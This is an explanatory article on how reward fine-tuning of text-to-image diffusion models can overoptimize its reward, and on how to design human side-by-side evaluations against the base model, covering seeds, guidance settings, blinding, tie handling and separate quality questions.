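# Human evaluation of text-to-image models fine-tuned on a reward

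## What reward fine-tuning does and why people must check the result

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then add a shorter stage, reward fine-tuning, which adjusts the model so that its images score higher on a reward, an automatic measure of image quality. This stage is now routine. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, report that most open-weight models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, have had some form of training on human preferences.

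Fine-tuning on a reward often improves a model's images. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open generator Stable Diffusion 2 and found that people preferred the new images to the base model's 80.3% of the time. But the same procedure can also raise the score while making the images worse, so a rising score alone doesn't show that the images have improved.

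### From noise and a prompt to an image

Many current generators are diffusion models. *DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an Apple project, describes the usual design. An encoder compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the training program adds random noise to the latent. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and a numerical version of the prompt, and learns to predict the noise or a closely related quantity.

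To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly (50 times in DiT-Air), removing some of the noise at each step. A decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels. The prompt guides every step, and the starting noise determines which of the many possible images for that prompt comes out. A number called the seed fixes that noise, so two versions of a model can start from the same point.

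Nothing in this training measures whether a person would like the picture. That is the gap a reward is supposed to fill.

### The common rewards

A reward model is a program that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and gives a score meant to predict human judgment. Most reward models learn from choices between images for the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers image A to image B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the images' scores. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such learned rewards from rule-based ones, which check a single property of the image. The names below recur throughout the literature. The training data listed for the first two and for HPSv3 come from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026).

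- ImageReward learned from about 137,000 expert judgments of prompt faithfulness, fidelity and harmlessness.
- PickScore is a version of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image and a text match, tuned on about 500,000 choices by users of a public web application.
- The HPS series (Human Preference Score) includes HPSv2, also built on CLIP, and HPSv3, which uses a larger vision-language model and about a million comparisons.
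- Aesthetic predictors, such as LAION's, put a small network on top of CLIP's image features and score looks alone, without the prompt.
- Text-recognition accuracy, or OCR, compares the lettering that software reads in the image with the string in the prompt.
- GenEval uses object detection to check whether the right objects appear, in the right number, colour and position.

Developers also mix rewards. *Mage-Flow* (2026) used separate rewards for text, aesthetic quality and meaning, and assigned each training prompt to exactly one of them.

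### Two ways to train against a reward

One way to fine-tune on a reward is to pass the reward's gradient back through the generator. Chen and colleagues did this with HPSv2, which gives each generated image a score r between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 − r. Because HPSv2 is a neural network, the program can use calculus to find how each pixel should change to raise the score, then carry that signal back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This takes a lot of memory, so they let the gradient flow through only half of the 50 steps. The method also requires a reward with a usable gradient, which a count of misspelt letters lacks.

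Reinforcement learning needs only the score. It treats each denoising step as an action and the final score as the reward. In GRPO, the variant used in most recent work, the program generates a group of images for one prompt and gives each an advantage, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, using the group's mean and standard deviation. The update makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the other steps less likely. When all the images in a group score almost the same, the deviation is close to zero, so dividing by it turns trivial differences into strong training signals. He and colleagues found that dropping the division reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

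A common safeguard is to penalize the tuned model, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. Under that penalty, the ideal tuned model produces an image with probability proportional to the base model's probability times exp(R/β), where R is the image's reward. If the base model makes two images equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.04 the tuned model makes the higher-scoring one about 12 times as often (exp(2.5)). The formula includes the reward but not true quality, so if the reward ranks the two images in the wrong order, the tuned model makes the worse one about 12 times as often.

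Both gradient methods and reinforcement learning can lead to this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues suspected that gradient methods are more prone to it because they use the reward model's gradients directly. They may be right, but the clearest damage in the newer studies comes from reinforcement learning.

### What overoptimization looks like

Overoptimization occurs when the training reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Many papers call this reward hacking, though they do not all mean quite the same thing by it. He and colleagues call a reward hackable if some model that maximizes it has lower true quality than the base model. This test is stricter because a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) can be well past its peak quality and still be better than the base model.

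Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic account of the symptoms in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, under four reward settings: HPS alone, the object detector Grounding DINO alone, both together, and a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colour and less accurate objects and positions. The detector and the matching model pushed the generator toward simple scenes with one object in the middle, and made images less varied and less realistic. Images from all four settings contained structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merging into a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

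Diffusion models show similar problems. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting after training on PickScore or HPS. Zhang and colleagues show that two gradient methods produce over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, a fine grain spread over the picture. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It reports that the more sharply a reward changes under small changes to the image, the lower the human preference (a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). Small changes such as fine grain can raise a reward that is this sensitive.

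With text recognition the cause is easier to trace, because the reward is a short formula. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) defines it as 1 − min(d, ℓ)/ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the requested string and d is the number of single-character edits between it and the string the software reads. If the requested string is "speed" and the software reads "sped", the reward is 0.8. Capitals and spaces are ignored, and extra text around the right string does not lower the reward. The formula does not measure the size of the letters, their place in the scene or anything else in the picture. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that training on this reward with Flow-GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, leads to very large lettering with unnatural content around it. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) describes flat, centred text that looks pasted onto the image.

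Even the reading is not fully reliable. *TextPecker* (2026) points out that text recognizers often return the correct spelling for malformed letters. The gain is still real. In the analysis that gives the formula, the mean reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, and the share of images whose string the software read back exactly rose from 0.19 to 0.64.

Two further symptoms are easy to miss in a single image. The first is drift toward one style. He and colleagues measured how far apart the images in a group were, and the distance fell from 21.8 for the base model to 18.2 after training on text recognition and 15.6 after training on GenEval. The second is lost prompt content, which people may not notice until they read the prompt, because the picture can still look good. Mannering and colleagues found that preference-tuned generation made faces look younger and more feminine, and could override a prompt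 that explicitly asked for an unattractive face.

### Why a rising held-out reward is weak evidence

The usual automatic check is a held-out reward, a score not used in training. Sometimes it detects a decline that the training reward misses. When He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text recognition without a penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 over 600 steps, while ImageReward fell from 0.83 to 0.61, HPSv3 from 9.70 to 8.11 and the aesthetic score from 5.07 to 4.67. *TextVerifier* (2026) reports the same pattern for another generator, Qwen-Image, whose base model scored higher on ImageReward than its text-tuned versions. These checks worked because a spelling test and a model of human preference measure very different things.

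The result is harder to judge when the training reward is itself a preference model. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with HPSv2 as the reward, PickScore rose from 21.5 to 22.1, the aesthetic score from 5.89 to 6.21 and GenEval from 79.0 to 82.9. But they had stopped the training early because they saw HPSv2 give very high scores to some poor images. The only reported measure that got worse was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It rose from 22.5 to 32.2 (lower is better), though they consider it less reliable after fine-tuning. They may well be right that the final model is better, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

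The training reward is q + e₁ and the held-out reward is q + e₂, where q is true quality and e₁ and e₂ are errors. Training can increase q + e₁ by raising either term. If the two errors have a common source, e₂ rises along with e₁, and the held-out reward can rise while q falls.

Learned rewards often share sources. PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP. According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), HPSv2 takes many of its prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts that also supplied ImageReward's training images. And as He and colleagues stress, every learned reward is accurate only near the images it was trained on, and a heavily tuned generator moves away from that region.

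Hong and colleagues tested one such error. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing an artifact for the same prompt, and counted how often each reward scored the clean image higher, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.50. HPS got 0.53, the aesthetic predictor 0.42, ImageReward 0.68 and UnifiedReward, a newer vision-language scorer, 0.65. The object detector got 0.58. It tied on 143 pairs and scored the clean image higher in 46 of the other 59. A team that trains on HPS and checks with the aesthetic predictor therefore has almost no automatic protection against artifacts such as a sixth finger.

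This is good evidence about the scores but weaker evidence about how bad the tuned models were, because no panel of people rated them. Hong and colleagues inspected the images themselves and otherwise relied on automatic scores and AI judges. One of those judges, GPT-4o, rated the smaller Janus-Pro as more realistic after HPS training (0.45, against 0.36 for the base model) and the larger one as less realistic (0.47, against 0.55).

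A second shared error is that the reward models tend to score attractive faces higher. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in photographs and correlated the strength of each edit with the reward. Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and a fourth preference model, MPS (0.49). ImageReward was the exception, at 0.30. *HPSv3* (2025) claims that its better reward reduces reward hacking. It may, but the model still rewards attractiveness, as HPSv2.1 does. A generator could raise all four scores just by making faces prettier.

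Putting the two scores next to a human comparison with the base model gives these main patterns:

| Training reward | Held-out reward | Human judgment | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement, unless people and scores share a bias |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Overoptimization that the held-out reward reveals |
| **Rises** | **Rises** | **Falls** | **Overoptimization that both scores miss: the case that matters most here** |
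| Rises | Falls | Rises | False alarm: the held-out reward penalizes a change people like |
| Flat or falls | Either | Rises | Real improvement that the training reward fails to register |

The marked row is identical to the first on the two scores, so someone has to look at the images to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues report an example of the marked row, a text-tuned model whose held-out faithfulness score rose slightly even though people picked it for faithfulness less often than the base model.

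Human ratings are not ground truth either. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. When comparing two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge fidelity and quality. Human raters can therefore share an error with the reward models, which learned from human choices. The extent of this depends partly on what the raters compare and what they are asked.

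## Setting up the side-by-side comparison with the base model

Each arm of a side-by-side comparison is one model together with its settings for generating images. Testing the effect of reward fine-tuning requires at least two arms, the fine-tuned model and the exact checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. Developers of a new training method usually also include the same base model fine-tuned with a competing method.

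### Why the base model must be an arm

Some studies compare the tuned model with a rival tuned model but not with the base model. This omits the most important comparison for detecting overoptimization, because a tuned model can beat every other tuned model and still be worse than its own base model.

Suppose people prefer the base model to tuned model A 60% of the time, and prefer A to tuned model B 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so the base model beats B with odds of (60/40) × (70/30) = 3.5, or about 78% of the time. A study that compared only A and B would report a 70% win rate for A but would not show that fine-tuning had made the images worse.

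In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a human evaluation that left out the base model. They compared three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on PickScore, one with their own method and the others with GRPO-Guard and DiffusionNFT. Eight evaluators, who did not know which method had produced each image, judged randomly generated images from a pool of 30 prompts on visual quality, prompt faithfulness and aesthetic preference. The study reports one pooled share per method: 51.4% for the new method, 29.4% for GRPO-Guard and 19.2% for DiffusionNFT. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward gains "do not merely reflect numerical over-optimization".

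The panel can't support that, because it didn't include the base model. All three tuned models could have fallen below the base model by different amounts, and the shares would look the same. The result is some evidence against the idea that more reward simply means worse images. In a separate test over three training runs, the new method reached a higher PickScore than DiffusionNFT (23.56 against 23.22), so if that idea were right, one would expect people to have preferred DiffusionNFT. But this evidence only concerns the gap between two tuned models.

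Giving the base model several tries per prompt makes it a stronger baseline. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The study compared one image from a public checkpoint, tuned on GenEval with Flow-GRPO, with the best of 16 base images, as chosen by a vision-language model. People found the tuned image correct for 75.9% of 398 prompts and the chosen base image correct for 70.4%. On the 79 prompts that asked for a spatial position, such as one object left of another, the base model was 37 points behind. On the other 319, the two were about level. Because 16 tries take about 16 times as much computing per prompt, this comparison tests whether fine-tuning is better than drawing more images, but it doesn't replace comparing one image from each model.

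### Sampling settings

Before generating any test images, the experimenter should fix the sampler (the numerical method that carries out the denoising steps), the number of steps, the resolution, the guidance and how prompts are processed for both models. If one model gets 40 steps and the other 20, the raters' choices will partly reflect the difference in steps. Bhatnagar used the same sampler, 40 steps and 512 × 512 pixels for every version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, cut all prompts at the same length, and recorded the main choices in a time-stamped plan.

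Guidance needs more care because its effect can be very large. At each denoising step, the program runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then pushes the prediction further in the direction from the empty-prompt output toward the prompted one. A common way to write this is v = v_empty + s(v_prompt − v_empty), where s is the guidance scale and s = 1 means no guidance. In *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the untuned generator Z-Image scored 0.258 on GenEval without guidance, 0.558 at a scale of 2 and 0.667 at a scale of 5, with the same weights each time.

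A poor choice of guidance setting for the base model can reverse the verdict on a tuned model. After Zheng and colleagues trained Z-Image on GenEval with a standard penalty, it scored 3.24 on DEQA, an automatic measure of image quality. The base model scored 3.02 without guidance and 3.92 at a guidance scale of 5. Fine-tuning therefore appears to improve image quality when the base model runs without guidance, but to harm it when the base model has the guidance it needs. The three rank in the same order on MUSIQ, a second quality score. Both scores are automatic, but human raters would be looking at the same images.

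The problem is common because some reward-tuned models work well without guidance. Xu and colleagues switched guidance off for training and evaluation to keep the comparison fair. That is reasonable for comparing three models trained without it, but it would be unfair to a base model added to the same panel.

Guidance is therefore an exception to the rule of identical settings. Each arm should run at a scale that suits it, and the experimenter should choose that scale on prompts outside the test. Bhatnagar tried four scales for the base model on 87 separate prompts and picked 7, although the usual 4.5 gave almost the same results. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) compares the base and tuned models at several guidance settings, and the tuned model has higher reward scores at every one. Few human studies can include that many arms, but a small extra comparison at a second base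 setting would at least show whether the result depends on the base model's guidance scale.

The main comparison should use the resolution of the final product. If developers tuned the model at a lower resolution, a test at that resolution may miss damage that appears in larger images.

Many image services have a language model expand the user's prompt before the generator receives it, a step that is easy to overlook. The added detail can improve a picture even when the generator hasn't changed. The experimenter should either turn rewriting off or give every arm the same rewritten text. Raters should see the original prompt, since the rewriter may have dropped part of the request.

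### Sharing seeds

Giving the tuned model and its base model the same seed removes one source of random variation from each pair. It also lets the experimenter see which images tuning fixed and which it broke, which the two models' average scores would not show. Using automatic checks, Bhatnagar found that the tuned model corrected 51.7% of the base model's failed images and broke 7.7% of its correct ones.

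Sharing seeds between the two models changes what the win rate measures. Suppose fine-tuning makes every image slightly better, but the starting noise affects quality far more. A careful rater would pick the tuned image nearly every time with shared seeds, but only a little more than half the time with separate seeds, because a base image with good starting noise would often beat a tuned image with bad starting noise. The shared-seed win rate shows how consistently fine-tuning helps, while the separate-seed win rate is closer to what a user would notice after generating one image from each model. A study should state whether it used shared or separate seeds.

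Shared seeds are usually better for finding damage from fine-tuning. The two pictures often have a similar layout, so a changed texture or a malformed hand is easier to spot. Several seeds per prompt are better than one, which is a small sample of what a model can do. Sharing seeds makes little sense when the other model is built on a different generator, because the same noise can lead to an unrelated picture.

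The same seed can produce different images on different hardware. Bhatnagar had to generate some images later on a second graphics card of the same type, and first confirmed that the card reproduced 128 earlier images pixel for pixel.

### Random order, hidden identity and no hand-picking

Software should place the tuned model's image on the left or right at random in each comparison, because some raters favor one side when they can't decide. If 60 of 200 comparisons are toss-ups and raters choose the left image in 40 of them, a tuned model whose images are always on the left gains 10 wins over an even split, or five percentage points. Recording the side as well as the choice allows a later check for this bias.

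Raters should not know which model produced an image, so the images should carry no model names, file names or watermarks, and both should be shown at the same size. Ideally, raters also don't know the study's hypotheses. Bhatnagar's three labellers were not authors, did not know the hypotheses and mostly saw single images in random order. Both images for a prompt went to the same labeller, so a strict or generous labeller affected both models alike.

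Blinding is imperfect here because reward fine-tuning often gives images a recognizable look. After 20 pairs in which one image has strong, saturated colour, a rater may work out that those images share a source. Random order can't prevent this. Mixing in pairs from other models, or giving each rater fewer pairs, may help.

Labellers must also see the images from each arm in the same way. In a later part of Bhatnagar's study, a labeller who rejected the first base image for a prompt saw another, and so on up to eight. A labeller found a correct base image for 79.1% of the prompts, the same share as with a single tuned image. But the labellers saw the base images for a prompt one after another, whereas they judged each tuned image once, among images for other prompts. Bhatnagar warns that this may favour the base model and treats the overall tie with caution.

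Hand-picking images can easily ruin the comparison, and Bhatnagar's automatic checks give an idea of how large the effect can be. A single random image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, rising to 58.8% when a vision-language model chose the best of 16. A perfect picker would have reached 75.6%, well above the 68.0% for a single random image from the tuned model. Showing the best of 16 from one model and the first image from the other can therefore reverse the result. It is safer to fix the seeds in advance and show every image they produce, including blurred or broken ones that will probably lose.

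Screening for offensive content is a legitimate exception. In its user study, *Cross-Resolution Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation* (2026) used 20 randomly chosen prompts for each of four base models, showed the pairs without model names and manually removed inappropriate or sensitive images. Screening can still favour a model if more of its images are removed. The person who screens should not know which model made an image, and should drop the prompt for every model in the comparison when they remove one. The study should also report how many prompts were dropped because of each model's images.

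### Win rates and ties

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, but there are three common ways to handle ties. Suppose a tuned model is compared with its base model 200 times and gets 80 wins, 60 ties and 60 losses. The table shows its win rate under each rule. The last column shows the win rates under the same rules for Bhatnagar's first human check, where a win means that a person found the tuned image correct and the chosen base image wrong, and a loss means the reverse. There were 59 wins and 37 losses, and the other 302 prompts count as ties.

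| Rule | 80 wins, 60 ties, 60 losses | 59 wins, 302 ties, 37 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Wins as a share of all comparisons | 40.0% | 14.8% |
| Wins as a share of wins and losses | 57.1% | 61.5% |
| Wins plus half the ties, as a share of all comparisons | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Under the first rule, a model can be ahead with a win rate far below 50%, so the win rate is hard to interpret without the loss rate. The second rule leaves out comparisons in which people saw no difference, which makes Bhatnagar's gap look large even though the two arms got the same verdict on three quarters of the prompts. The third rule keeps 50% as the point of equality. It gives the best single number, but the raw counts of wins, ties and losses are better because readers can compute all three rates from them.

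Some studies remove the tie button. If undecided raters then choose at random, the expected rate in the first example is still 55%. If they all choose the more vivid picture, and that is always the tuned one, the rate rises to 70% (140 of 200). This is a risk with a reward-tuned model because stronger colour is a symptom of overoptimization. A tie button lets raters report that they have no preference instead of forcing them to choose.

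A report should state whether it counts individual judgments or majority votes, because voting makes a modest preference look stronger. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) collected three judgments per pair and counted each one separately. Other studies first take a majority vote for each pair. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the tuned image, that image would win 60% of individual judgments but 64.8% of three-rater majority votes.

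A win rate also depends on the opponent. The same study compared each model's images with images drawn from the other two models. According to the study, the resulting win rates are not complementary, as they would be in a single head-to-head contest. A 60% win rate for one model does not imply a 40% win rate for another, and replacing one opponent with a weaker one could raise a model's win rate without any change to the model itself. Measuring a win rate over the base model therefore requires a direct comparison with it.

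### Pairs, votes, rankings and scores

Choosing between two images is simple for the rater and can pick up small differences, but it doesn't record how good the images are or how much better the winner is. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of arms, from three pairs for three arms to 15 for six. Elo ratings can combine the results from many pairs into one scale.

Having raters pick the best of several images takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs, but similar images split the vote. For example, 100 raters might see one base image and two tuned images that look almost alike. If 45 prefer the base image and the other 55 prefer the tuned look but split 28 to 27, the base model comes first with 45%, although either tuned model would beat it 55 to 45 in a direct comparison. The base model can also lose votes this way if the comparison includes a lightly tuned checkpoint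 whose images resemble its own.

This could affect the shares that Xu and colleagues report. Their method is closely related to DiffusionNFT, so the two may produce similar images and split votes. In that case, DiffusionNFT's last place wouldn't show that people prefer GRPO-Guard to it in a direct comparison. Xu and colleagues also don't specify whether evaluators chose among three images or judged pairs. In a three-way vote, the chance level for the 51.4% share would be 33.3%. If evaluators instead judged all three pairs equally often, each method took part in two thirds of the comparisons, so 51.4% of all wins would be a 77% win rate.

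Ranking avoids vote splitting because the rater puts every image in order. A ranking of four images contains six pairwise results, but they all come from one person looking at one screen, so they provide less evidence than six separate judgments. Ranking also takes longer, and the order of images in the middle may be close to arbitrary. Like pairwise choice, it doesn't record how much better one image is than another or whether any of them is good.

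In absolute rating, raters judge one image at a time, either with a score from 1 to 5 or by answering a yes-or-no question. This shows whether both models are failing, and a new arm can be added later without repeating every pair, as long as the raters and instructions stay the same. However, raters interpret the scale differently, their scoring can drift over a session, and two images with the same score may still differ noticeably side by side.

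Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared four formats for human annotation of prompt faithfulness. They generated images with four models for about 2,000 prompts and collected more than 100,000 annotations. One format was a side-by-side choice. In the other three, annotators rated single images by giving an overall score, marking each word of the prompt or answering questions about its parts. The choice of format sometimes changed the ranking of the models. On one of the two prompt sets, average overall scores put Imagen last, while the question format put Stable Diffusion 1.5 last.

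The side-by-side choice had lower inter-rater agreement than the two detailed formats. Its average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45 on one prompt set and 0.49 on the other, while the word and question formats ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. This favours detailed ratings, though perhaps less than it seems to, because people have good reason to disagree when they are forced to compare two images that are about equally faithful.

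Absolute ratings and side-by-side choices cannot simply replace each other. Even on prompts that Wiles and colleagues had selected for high agreement, the absolute ratings predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time. They recommend using at least one relative and one absolute format when money is short. Their advice concerns testing automatic metrics, but it suits a reward-tuned model equally well. A side-by-side choice against the base model shows which model people prefer, and a rating of each image shows whether it is acceptable at all.

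### The double-blind votes on DDRL

The largest human comparison of reward-tuned models among these studies includes the base model, though it mainly concerns video. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced DDRL, a method that combines reward training with the ordinary diffusion loss on real or synthetic data to keep the model close to that data. They applied it to two sizes of the video generator Cosmos2.5 and compared the results with the base model and two rival methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO. To give the rivals a fair chance, they used over 15% of their computing budget to find good training settings for them.

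For each comparison, a website drew a test prompt at random and showed two videos side by side in random order. The voter picked the better one or declared a tie, and saw no results until the voting was over. Fifteen people cast about 9,600 votes. Half of the voters were study authors, which weakens the blinding. They knew that DanceGRPO tended toward excessive colour and FlowGRPO toward blur, so they could sometimes have guessed the source of a video.

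Δ-Vote is the percentage of comparisons that a method won against DDRL minus the percentage that it lost. A negative value means that people preferred DDRL, as NVIDIA's project page for the method confirms. The study's worked example mistakenly gives 32.0 for a case in which DDRL wins 40.0% and loses 18.0%. The difference is 22.0, which would appear in the results table as −22.0 for the other method. Adding half of Δ-Vote to 50% gives the win rate with each tie counted as half a win, so −22.0 means that the other method had a win rate of 39% against DDRL. Δ-Vote doesn't show the number of ties, so a value of 10 could come from 55 wins and 45 losses in 100 comparisons, or from 10 wins and 90 ties.

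Voters preferred DDRL in all 24 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two training rewards, and generation from text or from a starting image. Its margin over the base model ranged from 4.2 to 22.9 points. The smallest margins could be due to chance, as the results table gives no confidence intervals, but DDRL's consistent lead is good evidence that it improved on the base model.

The evidence that the rival methods made the base model worse is more mixed. In a separate vote after 256 training iterations, people consistently preferred the base model's videos to those of DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, although both had higher rewards. Researchers would miss this failure if they left the base model out of the comparison. For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues stopped training at 128 iterations to limit the damage, and compared each rival only with DDRL. DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by less than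 the base model did in seven of the eight settings. This suggests that DanceGRPO may have been better than the base model at that stage, even though Ye and colleagues describe it as often exploiting the reward. But an indirect comparison can't settle the matter, because voters may have disliked the two models' videos for different reasons.

Ye and colleagues also ran a smaller test on images, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on text recognition. They chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy, and voters preferred DDRL to FlowGRPO by 22.1 points and to DanceGRPO by 53.0. They report no vote between DDRL and the base model. DDRL's images may well be as good as the base model's, since its PickScore was the same (0.865) and its ImageReward almost the same (1.14 against 1.13), but for images these held-out rewards are the only evidence.

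## Asking separately about prompt faithfulness, aesthetic quality and artifacts

Voters in the DDRL study judged only which of two videos was better. Their votes show which model people preferred, but not why. The reason matters for a reward-tuned model because training often improves one quality while worsening another, and a single vote combines the two.

### How an overall preference can hide damage

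Here is an invented example. A team compares an early and a late checkpoint of the same tuned model with the base model. Suppose each quality adds to or subtracts from the tuned model's overall advantage, measured as a score difference in the Bradley–Terry model. At the early checkpoint, the tuned images look slightly better (+0.4) and otherwise equal the base images. At the late checkpoint, they look much better (+1.4) but follow the prompt less well (−0.6) and contain more artifacts (−0.4). The total is still 0.4. If raters also answered a separate question about each quality, the tuned model would have these win rates over the base model:

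| Question (invented numbers) | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 60% | 60% |
| Aesthetic quality | 60% | 80% |
| Prompt faithfulness | 50% | 35% |
| Freedom from artifacts | 50% | 40% |

A team that asked only for an overall preference would conclude that the extra training had done no harm.

In this example the raters notice the damage and weigh it against the gain. In other cases they may miss it, especially when the picture is attractive. Rare faults also have little effect on the overall win rate. If malformed hands appear in 4% of base images and 10% of tuned images, and each such image loses a vote, the win rate drops by about six points at most. Slightly better colour in every image can easily make up for that.

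Averaging automatic scores causes the same problem. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared tuned versions of the open generator SDXL with the original, using five automatic scores. On PartiPrompts, a public set of 1,600 prompts, a version tuned with a method called MAPO had an average win rate of 57.2%. But its win rate was only 47.2% on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches the prompt, and 46.2% on PickScore. The aesthetic predictor raised the average most, with a win rate of 70.1%.

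### TextNorm: better faithfulness, worse images

An early human study found such a trade because it asked about the two qualities separately. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had found that ImageReward and PickScore often disagreed with people about whether an image matched its prompt. They proposed a correction called TextNorm. It compares the image's reward for the real prompt with its rewards for similar but wrong prompts, such as "a photo of three dogs" when the real prompt asks for two. If r₀ is the reward for the real prompt and r₁ to r_m are the rewards for the wrong ones, the corrected reward is

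exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_m/τ)).

A smaller τ makes a given difference in reward affect the score more. An image scores close to 1 only if it fits the real prompt much better than it fits the alternative prompts. The final reward combined corrected versions of ImageReward and PickScore.

To adjust the correction, Kim and colleagues used TIA2, their own set of 27,500 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated for 550 prompts. Three annotators labelled each image good or bad, or skipped it, and 41.6% of the images were labelled good by at least two of them. Annotators were instructed to judge the match with the prompt first, and to count poor image quality only if it was bad enough to affect the match. An image of the right animals in dull colours could still be labelled good.

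Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on this reward in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on the 10 highest-scoring of 100 images the model had generated for each prompt. The other was reinforcement learning with DDPO, an older relative of GRPO. For the human evaluation, they generated eight images for each of 30 prompts and split each prompt's images into two sets of four, for a total of 60 sets. Three annotators compared the TextNorm model with the original model and with models tuned on ImageReward or PickScore alone, voting separately on prompt faithfulness and image quality.

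After supervised fine-tuning, the TextNorm model won about twice as often as its opponents on faithfulness, with similar or slightly better image quality. After reinforcement learning, its advantage in faithfulness was larger, but image quality declined. Kim and colleagues suspect that the TIA2 labels caused the decline, because the annotators had mainly judged faithfulness. Reinforcement learning, as the more powerful method, may have optimized more strongly for faithfulness and so reduced quality.

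This may be part of the explanation, but the labels had limited influence. Kim and colleagues used them only to lightly tune τ and a penalty that applies when the two reward models disagree. A more direct cause may be the formula itself. Suppose a prettier image gets a higher reward whatever the prompt. With τ = 1 and one wrong prompt, rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 give a corrected reward of 0.62. If better looks raise both rewards by 0.3, to 1.3 and 0.8, the corrected reward is still 0.62. The correction cancels any part of the reward that depends on the image alone, so the generator isn't rewarded for making images prettier. In practice the cancellation is probably incomplete, because reward models don't simply add a score for looks to a score for faithfulness.

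The results of a test without fine-tuning fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues used each reward to pick the best of 16, 64 or 256 images from the original model. TextNorm's picks won on faithfulness two to three times as often as they lost to those of ImageReward and PickScore, and their quality was similar or slightly worse. This method can only select images that the original model generates, whereas reinforcement learning can move the generator much further from the original.

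With only one vote per comparison, the large gain in faithfulness could have hidden the loss of quality. The study's abstract mentions the wins on faithfulness but not that loss. The study also didn't ask annotators which image they preferred overall, so the votes can't show whether people would have preferred the images from reinforcement learning on balance.

### Where the usual questions come from

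Researchers asked about more than one aspect of an image before reward fine-tuning became common. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that 20 included a human evaluation. Of those, 18 assessed overall image quality and 14 assessed relevance to the prompt, so some assessed only one of the two.

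Researchers who study preference tuning now commonly ask raters three questions, best known from Diffusion-DPO, a method by Wallace and colleagues that trains a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images. In that work, raters chose the image they preferred overall given the prompt, the more visually appealing image regardless of the prompt, and the image that better fitted the text. The last two questions separate visual appeal from faithfulness, but none directly covers artifacts, which is a gap when evaluating a reward-tuned model. Raters may consider artifacts when judging visual appeal, but they can easily find a glossy portrait more appealing despite a malformed hand.

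Recent studies don't use these questions consistently. Xu and colleagues, for example, pooled the votes on several qualities into one share per method, so readers can't tell which quality a method won on. Kang and colleagues build on Diffusion-DPO and report win rates, but these come from reward models, not people.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked experts to pick the better of two images separately on aesthetics (visual appeal and composition), alignment (prompt faithfulness) and quality (fidelity, coherent structure and the absence of artifacts or distortions). They did not ask which image was better overall.

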